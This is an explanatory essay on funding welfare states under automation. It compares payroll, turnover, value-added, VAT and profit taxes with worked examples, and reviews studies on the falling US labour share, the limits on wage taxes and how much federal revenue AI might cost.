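# Taxing productivity instead of labour income to fund a welfare state under automation

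## How wages came to fund welfare states, and what taxing output would mean

In debates about automation, a tax on productivity means a tax on what firms produce. Most welfare states rely heavily on a narrower base, the wages firms pay, to fund pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits. If machines took over much of the work, a government could lose revenue just as more people needed support. The output would still exist and somebody would own it, which is why some propose taxing it directly. Several quite different taxes fit that description, and they differ in who pays and who can avoid paying.

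### The wage as a tax base

The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced the first national system of social insurance, with sickness cover in 1883, accident cover in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. Workers paid two thirds of the sickness contributions and employers paid one third. Employers alone paid for accident cover. Workers and employers split the pension contributions evenly, and the state added a subsidy. Wages were a convenient tax base because the benefits replaced lost wages and employers already kept payrolls from which they could deduct contributions.

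The United States followed with the Social Security Act of 1935. From 1937, employers and employees each paid 1 per cent of the first $3,000 of a worker's annual wages. President Franklin Roosevelt later defended the arrangement on political grounds, saying that people who had paid in would feel they had a right to their pensions and that no later politician would dare to take them away. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, argues that contributions also distort people's decisions less than income taxes do, because contributors earn an entitlement in return. A tax on output would weaken this link between contributions and entitlements, because it would not create a contribution record for each worker.

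Payroll contributions, the charges on wages that fund social insurance, grew along with the benefits. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that now has 38 members, they averaged 4.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1965 and 8.8 per cent in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Total taxes rose from 24.9 to 33.7 per cent of GDP over the same period, so contributions account for nearly half of the increase, although the OECD's membership also changed.

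Share of total tax revenue, all levels of government, 2023 (per cent):

| Tax | United States | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6 | 11.9 |
| Property taxes | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Value-added tax (VAT) | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Other taxes on goods and services | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| Other | 0.1 | 2.6 |

Countries differ widely from these averages. Czechia raises 45.5 per cent of its revenue from contributions, while Australia and New Zealand raise none. Denmark raises almost none, but 57.2 per cent of its revenue comes from personal income tax, so wages still help fund its welfare state. Not all income tax falls on pay, however. The OECD (2025) divides it among taxes on income from employment, capital, self-employment, and pensions and social transfers.

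Labour income is the main source of money for social protection in most countries, according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026). Automation is one worry about this base, but shrinking working-age populations also put it under pressure. A country with too few workers to support its pensioners would have reason to look for another base even without automation.

### Why the American figures disagree

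Writers on automation and tax often start from the share of American revenue that comes from labour, but their figures vary widely. The highest, about 84 per cent, appears in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, which counts all federal individual income tax and all payroll tax as tax on workers. But individuals also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of their own businesses.

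Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from payroll taxes and from individual income tax on sources other than business and investment. Payroll taxes bring in roughly 36 per cent of federal revenue and individual income tax roughly 49 per cent. About a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, and excluding it leaves 39 percentage points, for a total of 75 per cent. This total still includes tax on retirement income, which does not depend directly on current wages.

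Both figures are federal. States and cities rely much more on sales and property taxes, so including their revenue lowers the labour share. Personal income tax and contributions in the table above add up to 63.5 per cent, but that sum again treats all income tax as a tax on labour. If a fifth of income tax came from business and investment at every level of government, which is only a guess for the states, the figure would drop to about 55 per cent.

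Articles that cite "84 per cent" and articles that cite "two thirds" are describing much the same tax system. Three quarters is the most useful of these numbers for federal finances, but even two thirds is probably too high for the whole public sector.

### Where the labour share stands

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay, including benefits, came to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Pay has not necessarily fallen in dollars, but profits have grown faster. A payroll tax can therefore raise more money each year while covering a shrinking share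 of the economy.

A second official measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, puts labour's share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, which is long before the current generation of AI.

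DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, object to the usual reading of these numbers. If workers get half, they argue, it does not follow that owners get the other half. They split each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026 roughly as follows:

- 50.4 cents went to employees, 41.5 of it as wages and salaries and 8.9 as benefits.
- Nearly 17 cents went to owners as after-tax corporate profit, interest and rent, including 3.6 cents of "imputed" rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.
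- 6.7 cents went to the self-employed and to partners, as a mixture of pay and return on investment.
- Nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, the wearing-out of buildings, equipment and software.
- 9.8 cents went to governments in sales, property and corporate taxes, customs duties and the like.

Employees receive 68.3 per cent of what remains after depreciation and taxes are excluded. On this measure, their share rose from about 69 per cent in the late 1940s to about 75 per cent in the 1970s, then fell back to its current level, near the bottom of the post-war range. DiSalvo and York also fault the Bureau's method for the self-employed, which credits them with the average hourly pay of employees and treats the rest of their income as a return on capital. DiSalvo and York estimate that this remainder has grown from less than a fifth of self-employment income in 1990 to about half now, which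 lowers the measured labour share.

They are right that depreciation is nobody's income. But their own figures show the share of net income that clearly goes to capital rising from 17 per cent in 2000 to 22.6 per cent in 2026, so the recent shift towards owners remains even when depreciation is excluded. The gross figures are still useful to a tax designer, because some of the levies proposed in place of payroll contributions do fall on depreciation. The narrowest measure in the list, wages and salaries at 41.5 cents of the dollar, may matter most, because payroll contributions fall mainly on it. In the United States, the Social Security part of those contributions also stops at an annual earnings ceiling.

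Most OECD countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so governments lose revenue when income shifts from wages to profits. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates this effect. Its results for an average OECD member range from roughly flat revenue over ten years to a loss of up to 15 per cent.

### One firm, five taxes

Take a small furniture maker with six employees, no debts and its own workshop. All amounts are in thousands of dollars for one year.

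| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales (800 at home, 200 abroad) | 1,000 |
| Purchases from other firms (timber, power, services) | 400 |
| **Value added** (sales minus purchases) | **600** |
| of which wages | 360 |
| of which depreciation | 60 |
| of which profit | 180 |

The firm also buys a new saw for 100 that year. Accountants spread the price over the saw's working life rather than subtracting it all at once. The 60 of depreciation is this year's share of the cost of all the firm's equipment. If the firm paid interest or rent, value added would include those too.

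Suppose a government wants to raise 60 from this firm, and suppose for the moment that the firm does not react.

| Tax | What it falls on | Base | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax or payroll contribution | Wages | 360 | 16.7% |
| Turnover tax | All sales | 1,000 | 6% |
| Value-added levy | Sales minus purchases | 600 | 10% |
| VAT | Home sales minus purchases and new equipment | 300 | 20% |
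| Profit tax | Sales minus purchases, wages and depreciation | 180 | 33.3% |

The turnover tax has the lowest rate, but its defect is the worst because it taxes the same goods again each time one firm sells to another. Suppose the furniture maker's suppliers are a single company that sells it 400 of goods and buys nothing from anyone. A turnover tax then falls on that 400 and again on the furniture maker's sales of 1,000, for a total base of 1,400. If the two companies merge, the 400 becomes an internal transfer and the base drops to 1,000, although output is unchanged. The tax therefore favours firms that merge over those that stay separate. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood want any tax on AI services to exempt sales between businesses. A tax on value added avoids the problem because its base is 1,000 both before the merger (400 at the supplier plus 600 at the furniture maker) and after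 it.

In the relevant proposals, a value-added levy is a direct charge on each firm's value added that replaces the employer's payroll contribution. Its attraction is that if machines halved the wage bill, the wage tax would lose half its base, while value added could stay at 600. The levy is still mostly a tax on wages, because a 10 per cent levy amounts to 10 per cent each on wages, profit and depreciation, and wages make up 60 per cent of this firm's value added.

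Including depreciation in the tax base is a weakness. A machine that costs 100 and earns 100 over its life makes its owner no profit, yet a 10% levy on gross value added would collect 10. A government can avoid this by subtracting depreciation, which cuts the base to 540.

VAT has a similar name but works differently. The firm adds 20 per cent, or 160, to its home sales of 800. It claims back the 100 of VAT it paid on timber, power, services and the new saw, and sends the remaining 60 to the government. Firms further up the chain have sent in the other 100, so the government receives 160 in total, which is 20 per cent of what customers at home spent on furniture. Because firms reclaim the VAT on equipment in full and exports are untaxed, the tax falls on domestic consumption, even though businesses make every payment.

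The profit tax has the narrowest base of the five, and its effect depends on what kind of profit it taxes. If the owners have 1,500 invested in the firm and could earn 6 per cent elsewhere, they need 90 a year to stay in business, which economists call the normal return. The other 90 of profit is rent, meaning income above what it takes to get someone to invest or work. It might come from a monopoly, a good location or a patent. A tax on rent alone leaves the investment worth making, while a tax on the normal return discourages it. Korinek and Lockwood would like governments to get better at taxing rents as labour's share declines, but they concede that rent is hard to distinguish from the normal return in practice.

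### Two readings of "taxing productivity"

Productivity is a ratio, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. A government cannot collect revenue from a ratio to pay pensions, so "taxing productivity" must mean taxing something else.

Taxing output can mean charging every firm the same percentage of its value added, however many people it employs. At a rate of 10%, a furniture maker with value added of 600 pays 60, and so does a rival that produces the same value added with three workers. Denmark and Italy have both passed laws along these lines.

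Taxing productivity can also mean charging a rate that rises with output per worker. Suppose firms pay 10 per cent if value added per worker is 100 or less, and 20 per cent if it is higher. The furniture maker, at 100 per worker, still pays 60. The rival, at 200 per worker, pays 120. This version targets automation more directly, but firms could reduce their tax by merging. Suppose the rival merges with a cleaning company that has nine workers and 360 of value added. Separately, the two companies owe 120 and 36. Together, they have 960 of value added and twelve workers, or 80 per worker, and owe 96, so the merger saves them 60 without changing how anybody works.

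High output per worker is also a poor sign of automation, since oil companies and firms that earn most of their income from one patent have it too. A tax rate that rose with output per worker would hit them along with firms that had just replaced their staff, and it would penalise companies for getting more done with the people they have. Individual workers already face something similar, because a progressive income tax charges the most productive people the highest rates, to the extent that pay follows output.

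### Who ends up paying, and where

Economists use the word incidence for who bears the cost of a tax, which is often not the firm that sends in the money. Suppose the furniture maker pays each worker 60 and the government adds a 10 per cent employer contribution, so each worker now costs 66. If the firm then holds back raises until inflation brings the real cost per worker back to 60, the real wage has fallen to about 54.5 and the workers have borne the whole tax, though they were never billed for it. If real wages don't fall, the owners lose profit or customers pay more for tables.

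The outcome depends largely on who can walk away. The usual measure is elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 per cent. In the simplest competitive model, the workers' share of a small wage tax is

employers' elasticity ÷ (employers' elasticity + workers' elasticity)

where each elasticity measures how strongly that side's hours, demanded or offered, respond to the wage. With 0.6 for employers and 0.2 for workers, workers bear three quarters of the tax. The amounts at stake are large. For a single worker on the average wage, taxes on labour minus cash benefits took 35.1 per cent of labour costs across the OECD in 2025, according to the OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026* (2026). It also means that moving a charge from payrolls to value added may change who bears it by less than the new label suggests, because so much of value added is wages.

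A country can tax what people produce there, wherever the buyer lives (the origin basis), or what its residents buy, wherever it is made (the destination basis). Value-added levies normally follow the origin basis and VAT the destination basis. If the furniture maker moves its workshop across the border but still sells 800 of tables to its old customers, the home government loses the 60 it had been collecting from a 10 per cent value-added levy. Under a 20 per cent VAT, it still collects 160, at the border instead of from the workshop.

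## The extreme case: a few workers produce almost everything

The logic of taxing output is easiest to follow in an economy of 100 people. Sixty of them work and earn 10 each, so wages total 600. The other forty are children, pensioners and people too ill to work. Output is 1,000, and the other 400 goes to the owners of firms, machines and land, who must use some of it to replace worn-out equipment. The government spends 300 a year on pensions, health care and other benefits, and pays for all of it with a single tax.

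If a tax on wages funds the welfare state, the rate needed is the welfare bill divided by total wages. The table shows how this rate rises as machines take over more of the work and wages shrink, assuming that output and the bill stay the same and nobody reacts to the tax.

| Labour share | Total wages | Wage tax needed | Levy on all output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 400 | 75% | 30% |
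| 20% | 200 | 150% | 30% |

The wage tax reaches 100 per cent when wages fall to 30 per cent of output, the share needed to fund welfare. Below that point, even taking all wages would not cover the welfare bill. The levy on output stays at 30 per cent. If it comes out of wages and owners' income in proportion, workers bear 180 of the 300 at a labour share of 60 per cent, but only 60 at a labour share of 20 per cent, and owners bear the rest.

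### How much growth helps

Firms would hardly automate on this scale if output stayed flat. Suppose it doubles to 2,000.

| Labour share | Total wages | Wage tax if the bill stays at 300 | Wage tax if the bill rises to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,200 | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 800 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 400 | 75% | 150% |

The output levy would need to be 15 per cent if the welfare bill stays fixed and 30 per cent if it rises. Growth keeps the wage tax workable only to the extent that welfare spending grows more slowly than output.

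The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that growth keeps the American tax base safe. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) starts from a labour share of 57 per cent and revenue of $4.7 trillion, and assumes that GDP grows at its 2004–2024 average rate. For revenue to fall below its starting level, the labour share would have to drop to about 52 per cent within one year, or to about 21 per cent by year ten.

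The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are generous. Revenue grows by about 4 per cent in the first year, roughly twice the real growth rate of those two decades, so about half of that growth is inflation. With real growth of 2 per cent a year, the government would have less purchasing power in year ten than at the start if the labour share fell to about 39 per cent. ITIF's 17 per cent tax rate on labour also implies that labour supplies only about 57 per cent of revenue, whereas Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* puts it at three quarters of federal revenue. With both changes, the threshold rises to about 43 per cent. Reaching it would still take a fall of 14 percentage points in ten years, about as much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics measured for nonfarm businesses between 1960 and 2026.

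ITIF's model also leaves out spending. It shows when revenue would fall below today's level, but a welfare state with growing costs would run short of money sooner. American pensions fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. The formula for a new Social Security pension applies different percentages to different bands of past earnings, and the boundaries of those bands rise with wages, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). If wages stagnated while output doubled, new pensions would stagnate too. They would be easier to pay for, but pensioners would miss out on the growth.

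### Whether the few or the owners keep the money

When a few workers produce almost everything, who gets the income depends on how easily those workers can be replaced. Suppose five people run machines that make 900 of the total output of 1,000, and the other 55 workers make the remaining 100. Firms will bid up the pay of the five sharply if nobody else has their skill. But if any of the 60 workers could run the machines, the owners need to pay only enough to fill the jobs.

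| | Before automation | The few keep it as pay | The owners keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of the five | 50 | 540 | 5 |
| Wages of the other 55 | 550 | 60 | 55 |
| **Total wages** | **600** | **600** | **60** |
| Owners' income | 400 | 400 | 940 |
| Wage tax needed, no cap | 50% | 50% | 500% |
| Wages below a cap of 12 per person | 600 | 120 | 60 |
| Levy on output needed | 30% | 30% | 30% |

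When the few productive workers receive the money as pay, an ordinary wage tax raises the same amount as before. Five people pay 270 of the 300 collected, so the government would lose most of this revenue if they left, but it doesn't need a new tax base.

Capped contributions raise much less. If the government charges contributions only on the first 12 of each person's wage, the base drops from 600 to 120, made up of 12 from each of the five and the 60 that everyone else earns. At the old rate of 50 per cent, contributions bring in 60 instead of 300. Raising the cap in line with average wages doesn't help, because the average is still 10.

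The United States has a cap like this. Employees and employers each pay 6.2 per cent of earnings for Social Security up to a maximum wage, and 1.45 per cent of all earnings for Medicare, the health programme for older people, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Social Security Changes*. HRMorning's *SSA Bumps Up Social Security Taxable Wage Base For 2027* (2026) reports that the maximum is $184,500 in 2026 and will be $192,300 in 2027. An employee earning $10 million therefore pays the same $11,439 in Social Security tax this year as one earning $184,500.

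The cap rises with average wages, and the share of people earning less than the cap has stayed at roughly 94 per cent. But the share of covered earnings that is taxed fell from 90 per cent in 1982 to 83 per cent in 2020, which the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* attributes to growing inequality in earnings. If that share had stayed at 90 per cent, the same tax rate would have raised about 8 per cent more in 2020. So contributions can lose part of their base even when labour's share of national income holds steady.

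Removing the cap is the obvious fix, but the cap also limits the earnings that count towards a pension. Without it, either the five workers would build up pensions to match a salary of 108, or the government would have to break the link between contributions and benefits that Roosevelt valued.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, show how such salaries could come about. In their model, engineers are essential to building AI, clerks do work that AI can replace, and teachers and nurses use AI but can't be replaced by it. No firm will pay a clerk more than the price of the AI that does the same work, and that price falls relative to other goods as AI improves. Engineers' pay rises because every other industry has to compete with AI companies to hire them. While firms still employ clerks alongside AI, teachers' pay grows in line with GDP, engineers' pay grows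 faster, and clerks' pay falls. The gap depends only on how productive AI is. If engineers account for half the cost of making AI, the model's equations imply that each doubling of its productivity quadruples the ratio of engineers' pay to clerks' pay.

A tax on engineers can then leave everybody better off than before AI. Keeping clerks at their old standard of living requires a tax rate that first rises and later falls, because engineers eventually earn so much that a small share of their income is enough. The rate has to keep rising if clerks are to share equally in the growth.

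This result is encouraging for wage taxes, but it follows largely from the model's assumptions. Jackson and Kanik leave capital out of production, so under competition all income goes to workers. They also assume that engineers work the same amount whatever the tax. When they let a single company control AI, some of the income becomes monopoly profit. Early on, that profit is too small to compensate the clerks, so the government has to tax engineers as well. Later, taxing the profit alone is enough.

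High pay for a few could also be temporary. In *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, Korinek (2020) lists skilled workers among the groups that governments could tax because they have gained from technology, but adds that AI may make them redundant too. The economy would then move from the middle column of the table to the last one.

The tax base has to change only if the owners keep the money. Total wages are then 60, so even a 100 per cent tax on them would leave 240 of the bill unpaid. The new base could be the owners' income instead of output. A tax on their 940 would need a rate of 32 per cent, barely more than the levy's 30, because so little of output is still wages. If depreciation takes 17 per cent of output, roughly the American figure for 2026, the owners' net income is 770 and a tax on it would need a rate of 39 per cent.

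In either case the bill would probably grow. If the five earn 108 each, the other 55 workers earn about 1 each instead of 10. Topping them up to 5, half their old pay, would cost another 215 and bring the total to 515. If the owners keep the money, all sixty workers would need topping up and the total would be 540. An output levy would have to take more than half of everything produced.

### The most a wage tax can raise

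The arithmetic so far ignores that people may work less when the tax goes up. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) accounts for this and derives the largest share of output that a government could collect from a tax on labour. It uses a standard production function, in which output is A × K^a × L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is hours of work, A is the general level of technology and a is the capital share. The derivation has five steps.

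1. In a competitive economy, workers receive the share 1 − a of output, Y. A wage tax at rate t therefore raises t × (1 − a) × Y.
2. People work less as the tax rises. Hours are L₀ × (1 − t)^e, where L₀ is the number of hours without the tax and e is the elasticity of labour supply. With e = 0.5, a 50 per cent tax cuts hours by 29 per cent.
3. Output falls by less than hours do, because the machines are still there. It equals Y₀ × (1 − t)^(e(1−a)), where Y₀ is output without the tax. With a = 0.4, losing 29 per cent of hours costs 19 per cent of output.
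4. A slightly higher rate raises revenue by a proportion 1/t for each unit of the increase, and the shrinking base lowers it by a proportion e(1 − a)/(1 − t). Revenue peaks where the two are equal, at t = 1/(1 + e(1 − a)).
5. Multiplying that rate by the labour share gives the maximum revenue as a share of output:

(1 − a) ÷ (1 + e(1 − a))

For an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives these limits. The last column, calculated using step 3, compares the revenue with what the economy would produce without the tax.

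| Capital share | Rate that raises most | Maximum revenue, share of actual output | Maximum revenue, share of untaxed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 77% | 46% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 91% | 18% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 5% | 4% |

The welfare bill of 30 per cent is well below the 46 per cent limit, but by the time the tax reaches that limit, it has shrunk output by more than a third. If the 100 people would produce 1,000 without any tax, a wage tax can raise at most 297 from them, just short of the bill of 300, and they would then work less than half the hours they would work untaxed. The 50 per cent rate from the first table would raise 244 rather than 300.

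How strongly people react to tax matters less as the capital share grows. At a capital share of 0.8, the limit is 20 per cent of output if nobody reacts, 18 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and 17 per cent with an elasticity of 1. The limit is low mainly because wages are a small part of output, so it would not rise much even if workers were indifferent to tax.

The model holds the capital stock and the consumption tax constant. Holding capital constant makes the limit too high, because the return on machines falls when fewer people work with them, and owners would invest less. If capital shrank in proportion to hours, the formula would become (1 − a)/(1 + e), and the limit at a capital share of 0.4 would be 40 per cent instead of 46. The model also has a single flat tax rate, and its workers can cut their hours but cannot emigrate, which matters a great deal if five people pay most of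 the tax.

The limit is a share of output, so the revenue it allows rises if output grows. Korinek and Lockwood point out that labour income could rise in absolute terms even as its share shrinks. If output grew tenfold to 10,000, a limit of 5 per cent would still allow revenue of about 490. That would easily cover a bill of 300, but not if the bill also grew tenfold, to 3,000. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to turn mainly to consumption taxes as labour's share of income shrinks.

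The same equations apply to a levy on output, which also reduces what people take home. To raise 300 from the 100 people, the levy must be about 34 per cent when the labour share is 60 per cent and about 31 per cent when it is 20 per cent. The levy therefore gets easier to run as the labour share falls, while the wage tax becomes impossible. But the equations hold the capital stock fixed, so they leave out the main objection to the levy, which is that it discourages investment. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a levy on AI reduces the supply of AI, output settles at about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, and revenue is 5 to 25 per cent lower than it would be if supply did not respond. With the same shortfall, a levy meant to raise 300 would bring in between 225 and 285.

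### Charging more for high output per worker

A government might prefer to tax only the firm with five workers. Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, proposed an "automation tax" and a self-employment tax for corporations, so that firms producing with few people would still contribute. The most direct way to target such a firm is to tie the tax rate to output per worker. Suppose the government takes a third of value added from firms that produce more than 20 per worker, and nothing from the others. The five-worker firm produces 180 per worker, so it owes 300, which is the whole welfare bill.

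The firm has several ways out besides merging with a labour-intensive company:

- **Hiring idle staff.** With 40 more people on the payroll, the firm has 45 workers and produces exactly 20 for each of them, so it owes nothing. If wages are down to 1, this costs 40 and saves 300. The economy also loses about 73 of output that those people were making elsewhere.
- **Outsourcing.** The firm can pay another company 810 a year to do the automated part of the work. Its own value added drops to 90, or 18 per worker. The other company may have no employees at all, in which case its output per worker doesn't exist and the law needs a special rule for it. It may also be abroad.
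- **Splitting.** A firm with 30 workers and value added of 750 produces 25 per worker and owes 250. It can put 25 workers and 500 of value added into one company, which is exempt, and leave five workers and 250 in another, which owes 83. Nobody's job has to change, as long as the prices the two companies charge each other produce the right split.

The government could stop the split by treating companies with the same owner as one firm. That would not address idle staff or independent suppliers, and it would make mergers more attractive.

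San Francisco has a tax with a similar structure, but it uses a ratio of pay. Since 2022, the city has taxed large companies' local receipts at a higher rate the more their best-paid executive earns relative to their median employee. It cut the rates by 80 per cent in 2024. Proposition D, on the June 2026 ballot, would have raised them above their original level, to between 0.183 and 1.121 per cent. It would also have calculated the median from all of a company's employees rather than only those in San Francisco.

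That second change shows how much the tax depends on which workers are counted. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Raising the Overpaid Executive Gross Receipts Tax / Reducing Business Taxes* (2026) assumes that lower pay outside the city would raise the typical pay ratio by two thirds. A hypothetical technology company's ratio would rise from 350 to 583, and its proposed tax rate from 0.556 to 0.93 per cent, even if nothing else about the company changed. The company would owe $28.1 million. It could cut that to about $209,000 by moving all its jobs out of the city, because most of its local receipts are classed as local based on where its staff work.

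The tax would also fall disproportionately on retailers. The San Francisco Controller's Office estimated that they would pay 27 per cent of it, although they make up only 5 per cent of the city's broader business tax base. Shops employ many low-paid people, which raises their pay ratio, so a company could reduce its rate by replacing its cashiers with machines. A charge on output per worker would at least avoid rewarding companies for doing this. Voters rejected the measure (Kamisher and Carson, 2026, *San Francisco’s ‘Overpaid CEO’ Tax Quashed with Billionaire Help*).

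Even if no firm tried to avoid the tax, output per worker would be a strange thing to tax, because it credits staff with everything the machines and data contribute. Suppose an engineer, an AI model and a set of customer records together produce 900, and production stops if any one of them is missing. Crediting each with the output that would be lost without it gives a total of 2,700. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) gives the example of a worker who presses the machines' on-switch every morning. Nothing is produced without that worker, and output per worker is enormous. But a second switch-presser would add almost nothing, and the job pays next to nothing because anybody can do it. A tax on "the worker's output" would really fall on whoever owns the machines, and a levy on value added reaches those owners without counting workers.

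### Whether wages would really collapse

The switch-presser is an example of what Korinek and Juelfs call weak redundancy: the market wage has fallen below the cost of keeping a person alive, although some jobs still need people. Under strong redundancy, machines can do every job for less than that cost. A person can earn no more from a job than it costs to have a machine do it, so wages in replaceable work fall as machines get cheaper. In an illustration from 2022, a machine able to do a person's most valuable work costs $1 billion, subsistence costs $1,000, and the price of machines halves every two years, so strong redundancy arrives in about 40 years. The starting price seems high now that AI agents routinely do a skilled programmer's day of work.

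The usual objection is that people will keep paying for work done by other people. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where part of a service's value lies in who provides it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a very mild preference for human-made things could keep the labour share high, or even push it towards 100 per cent.

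Suppose people spend 500 on machine-made goods and 500 on care, teaching and live music. The price of the goods then falls by 90 per cent, and people buy twice as many. They now spend 100 on goods, which leaves 900 for services. Machines produce twice as much, but the share of spending that goes to machine-made goods has fallen from a half to a tenth. If most of the price of a service goes to workers' pay, the wage tax now has a larger base than before.

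This works only if people spend the savings on human services. Owners who put their income into more machines create no such wages. Korinek and Juelfs add that customers must be able to tell a human from a machine, prefer the human even when the machine does the job better, and have enough income to pay the human. The last condition looks doubtful if a handful of owners receive 940 of every 1,000. Welfare payments would help, since recipients could spend them on each other's services.

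How far wages fall depends heavily on how much people and AI complement each other at work, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) emphasises, and economists have little evidence yet on how much people will complement much better AI. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the labour share settles between 40 and 67 per cent, depending on how many new tasks for people appear. In the 100-person economy, the wage tax would be 75 per cent at the low end of that range and 45 per cent at the high end.

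Jobs that survive automation need not pay well enough to fund the welfare state. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports on a paper by Pascual Restrepo, who argues that much human work will survive because automating it isn't worthwhile. He may be right, but when the owners keep the money in the 100-person economy, all sixty workers still have jobs, and taxing away their entire wages would cover only a fifth of the welfare bill.

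## How much revenue the United States could lose

Estimates differ even on whether AI would leave the US federal government with less money. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, warn of large losses. Three economists at Harvard and the Brookings Institution find that the national debt would be smaller with AI than without it, even if owners kept all the gains. ITIF calculates that revenue would fall only if labour's share of income dropped sharply. These estimates conflict less than they seem to because each uses a different comparison.

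### New jobs and the price of AI

Price and Suresh (2026) set out four scenarios in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. The scenarios differ in whether people who lose their work to AI find other jobs, and in whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or competition forces them to sell AI for roughly what it costs to run. Price and Suresh apply the scenarios to an economy in which AI has displaced 10 per cent of the workforce and to a hypothetical one in which it has displaced all workers. Their report replaces a 2025 RAND working paper.

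A single slice of salary shows why these two questions matter so much. The top federal income tax rate on pay is 37 per cent and the corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Take a lawyer who pays the top rate on the last $100,000 of salary. With Medicare contributions of 2.9 per cent, the government collects $39,900 from that slice. Then AI takes over the work. If its running costs are negligible, the government collects the following:

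| | The lawyer finds equally paid work | The lawyer finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI sold at a monopoly price | $60,900 | $21,000 |
| AI sold at cost | $39,900 | $0 |

If one AI company has a monopoly, the law firm pays it the $100,000 it used to pay the lawyer, and all of it is taxable profit. If AI is sold at cost, competition between law firms passes the saving on to clients through lower fees. The clients are better off, but nobody earns taxable income from the work any more. A country with a VAT would collect some tax when clients spent the money they had saved, but the United States has no VAT.

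The left-hand column shows where the economy ends up and leaves out the months or years that displaced workers spend looking for jobs. Price and Suresh estimate that even if these workers eventually find jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to that of a recession.

They also conclude that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. That fits the table, but the table leaves out the tax shareholders pay. If they realised the remaining $79,000 as capital gains at the top rate of 23.8 per cent, they would owe another $18,800, and the government would get back almost everything it lost. But retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of the stock, and other owners can put off the tax by not selling. The loss under monopoly therefore depends heavily on how much of this second tax the government collects.

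If AI is cheap and displaced workers stay out of work, dollar prices and incomes could also fall even though the economy produces as much as before. The government's debts would stay fixed in dollars. With debt at 101 per cent of GDP, a 10 per cent fall in dollar GDP would raise the ratio to 112 per cent even without new borrowing.

*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026), a RAND brief published in November, suggests that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. The brief puts labour's contribution to federal revenue at about two thirds, while Price and Suresh use the inflated figure of 84 per cent.

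If those hours paid average wages, nobody found new work and the government collected nothing from AI profits, revenue would be 7 to 10 per cent lower than otherwise. If they paid twice the average, it would be 13 to 20 per cent lower. Progressive tax rates would make the second loss somewhat larger, and taxing AI profits at half the rate on labour would halve both losses.

### What growth does to the debt

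The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, projects that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 30 years. The CBO assumes that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital combined, grows by 1.1 per cent a year in nonfarm businesses. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) add AI's contribution to that rate and vary their assumptions about who receives the extra income.

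| Who receives the extra income | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years (share of GDP) | Change in debt from the CBO projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to existing income | 0.5 points | none | +16% | 136% | −39 points |
| The richest fifth | 0.5 points | none | +16% | 126% | −49 points |
| The richest fifth, while others lose jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | +16% | 126% | −49 points |
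| Only owners of capital, in the richest fifth | 1 point | 6% | +35% | 126% | −49 points |

Debt is lower in every row, but higher revenue is a minor reason. When everyone shares the gains, 30 points of the 39-point difference come from non-interest government spending growing more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt, and 2 come from revenue rising faster than GDP.

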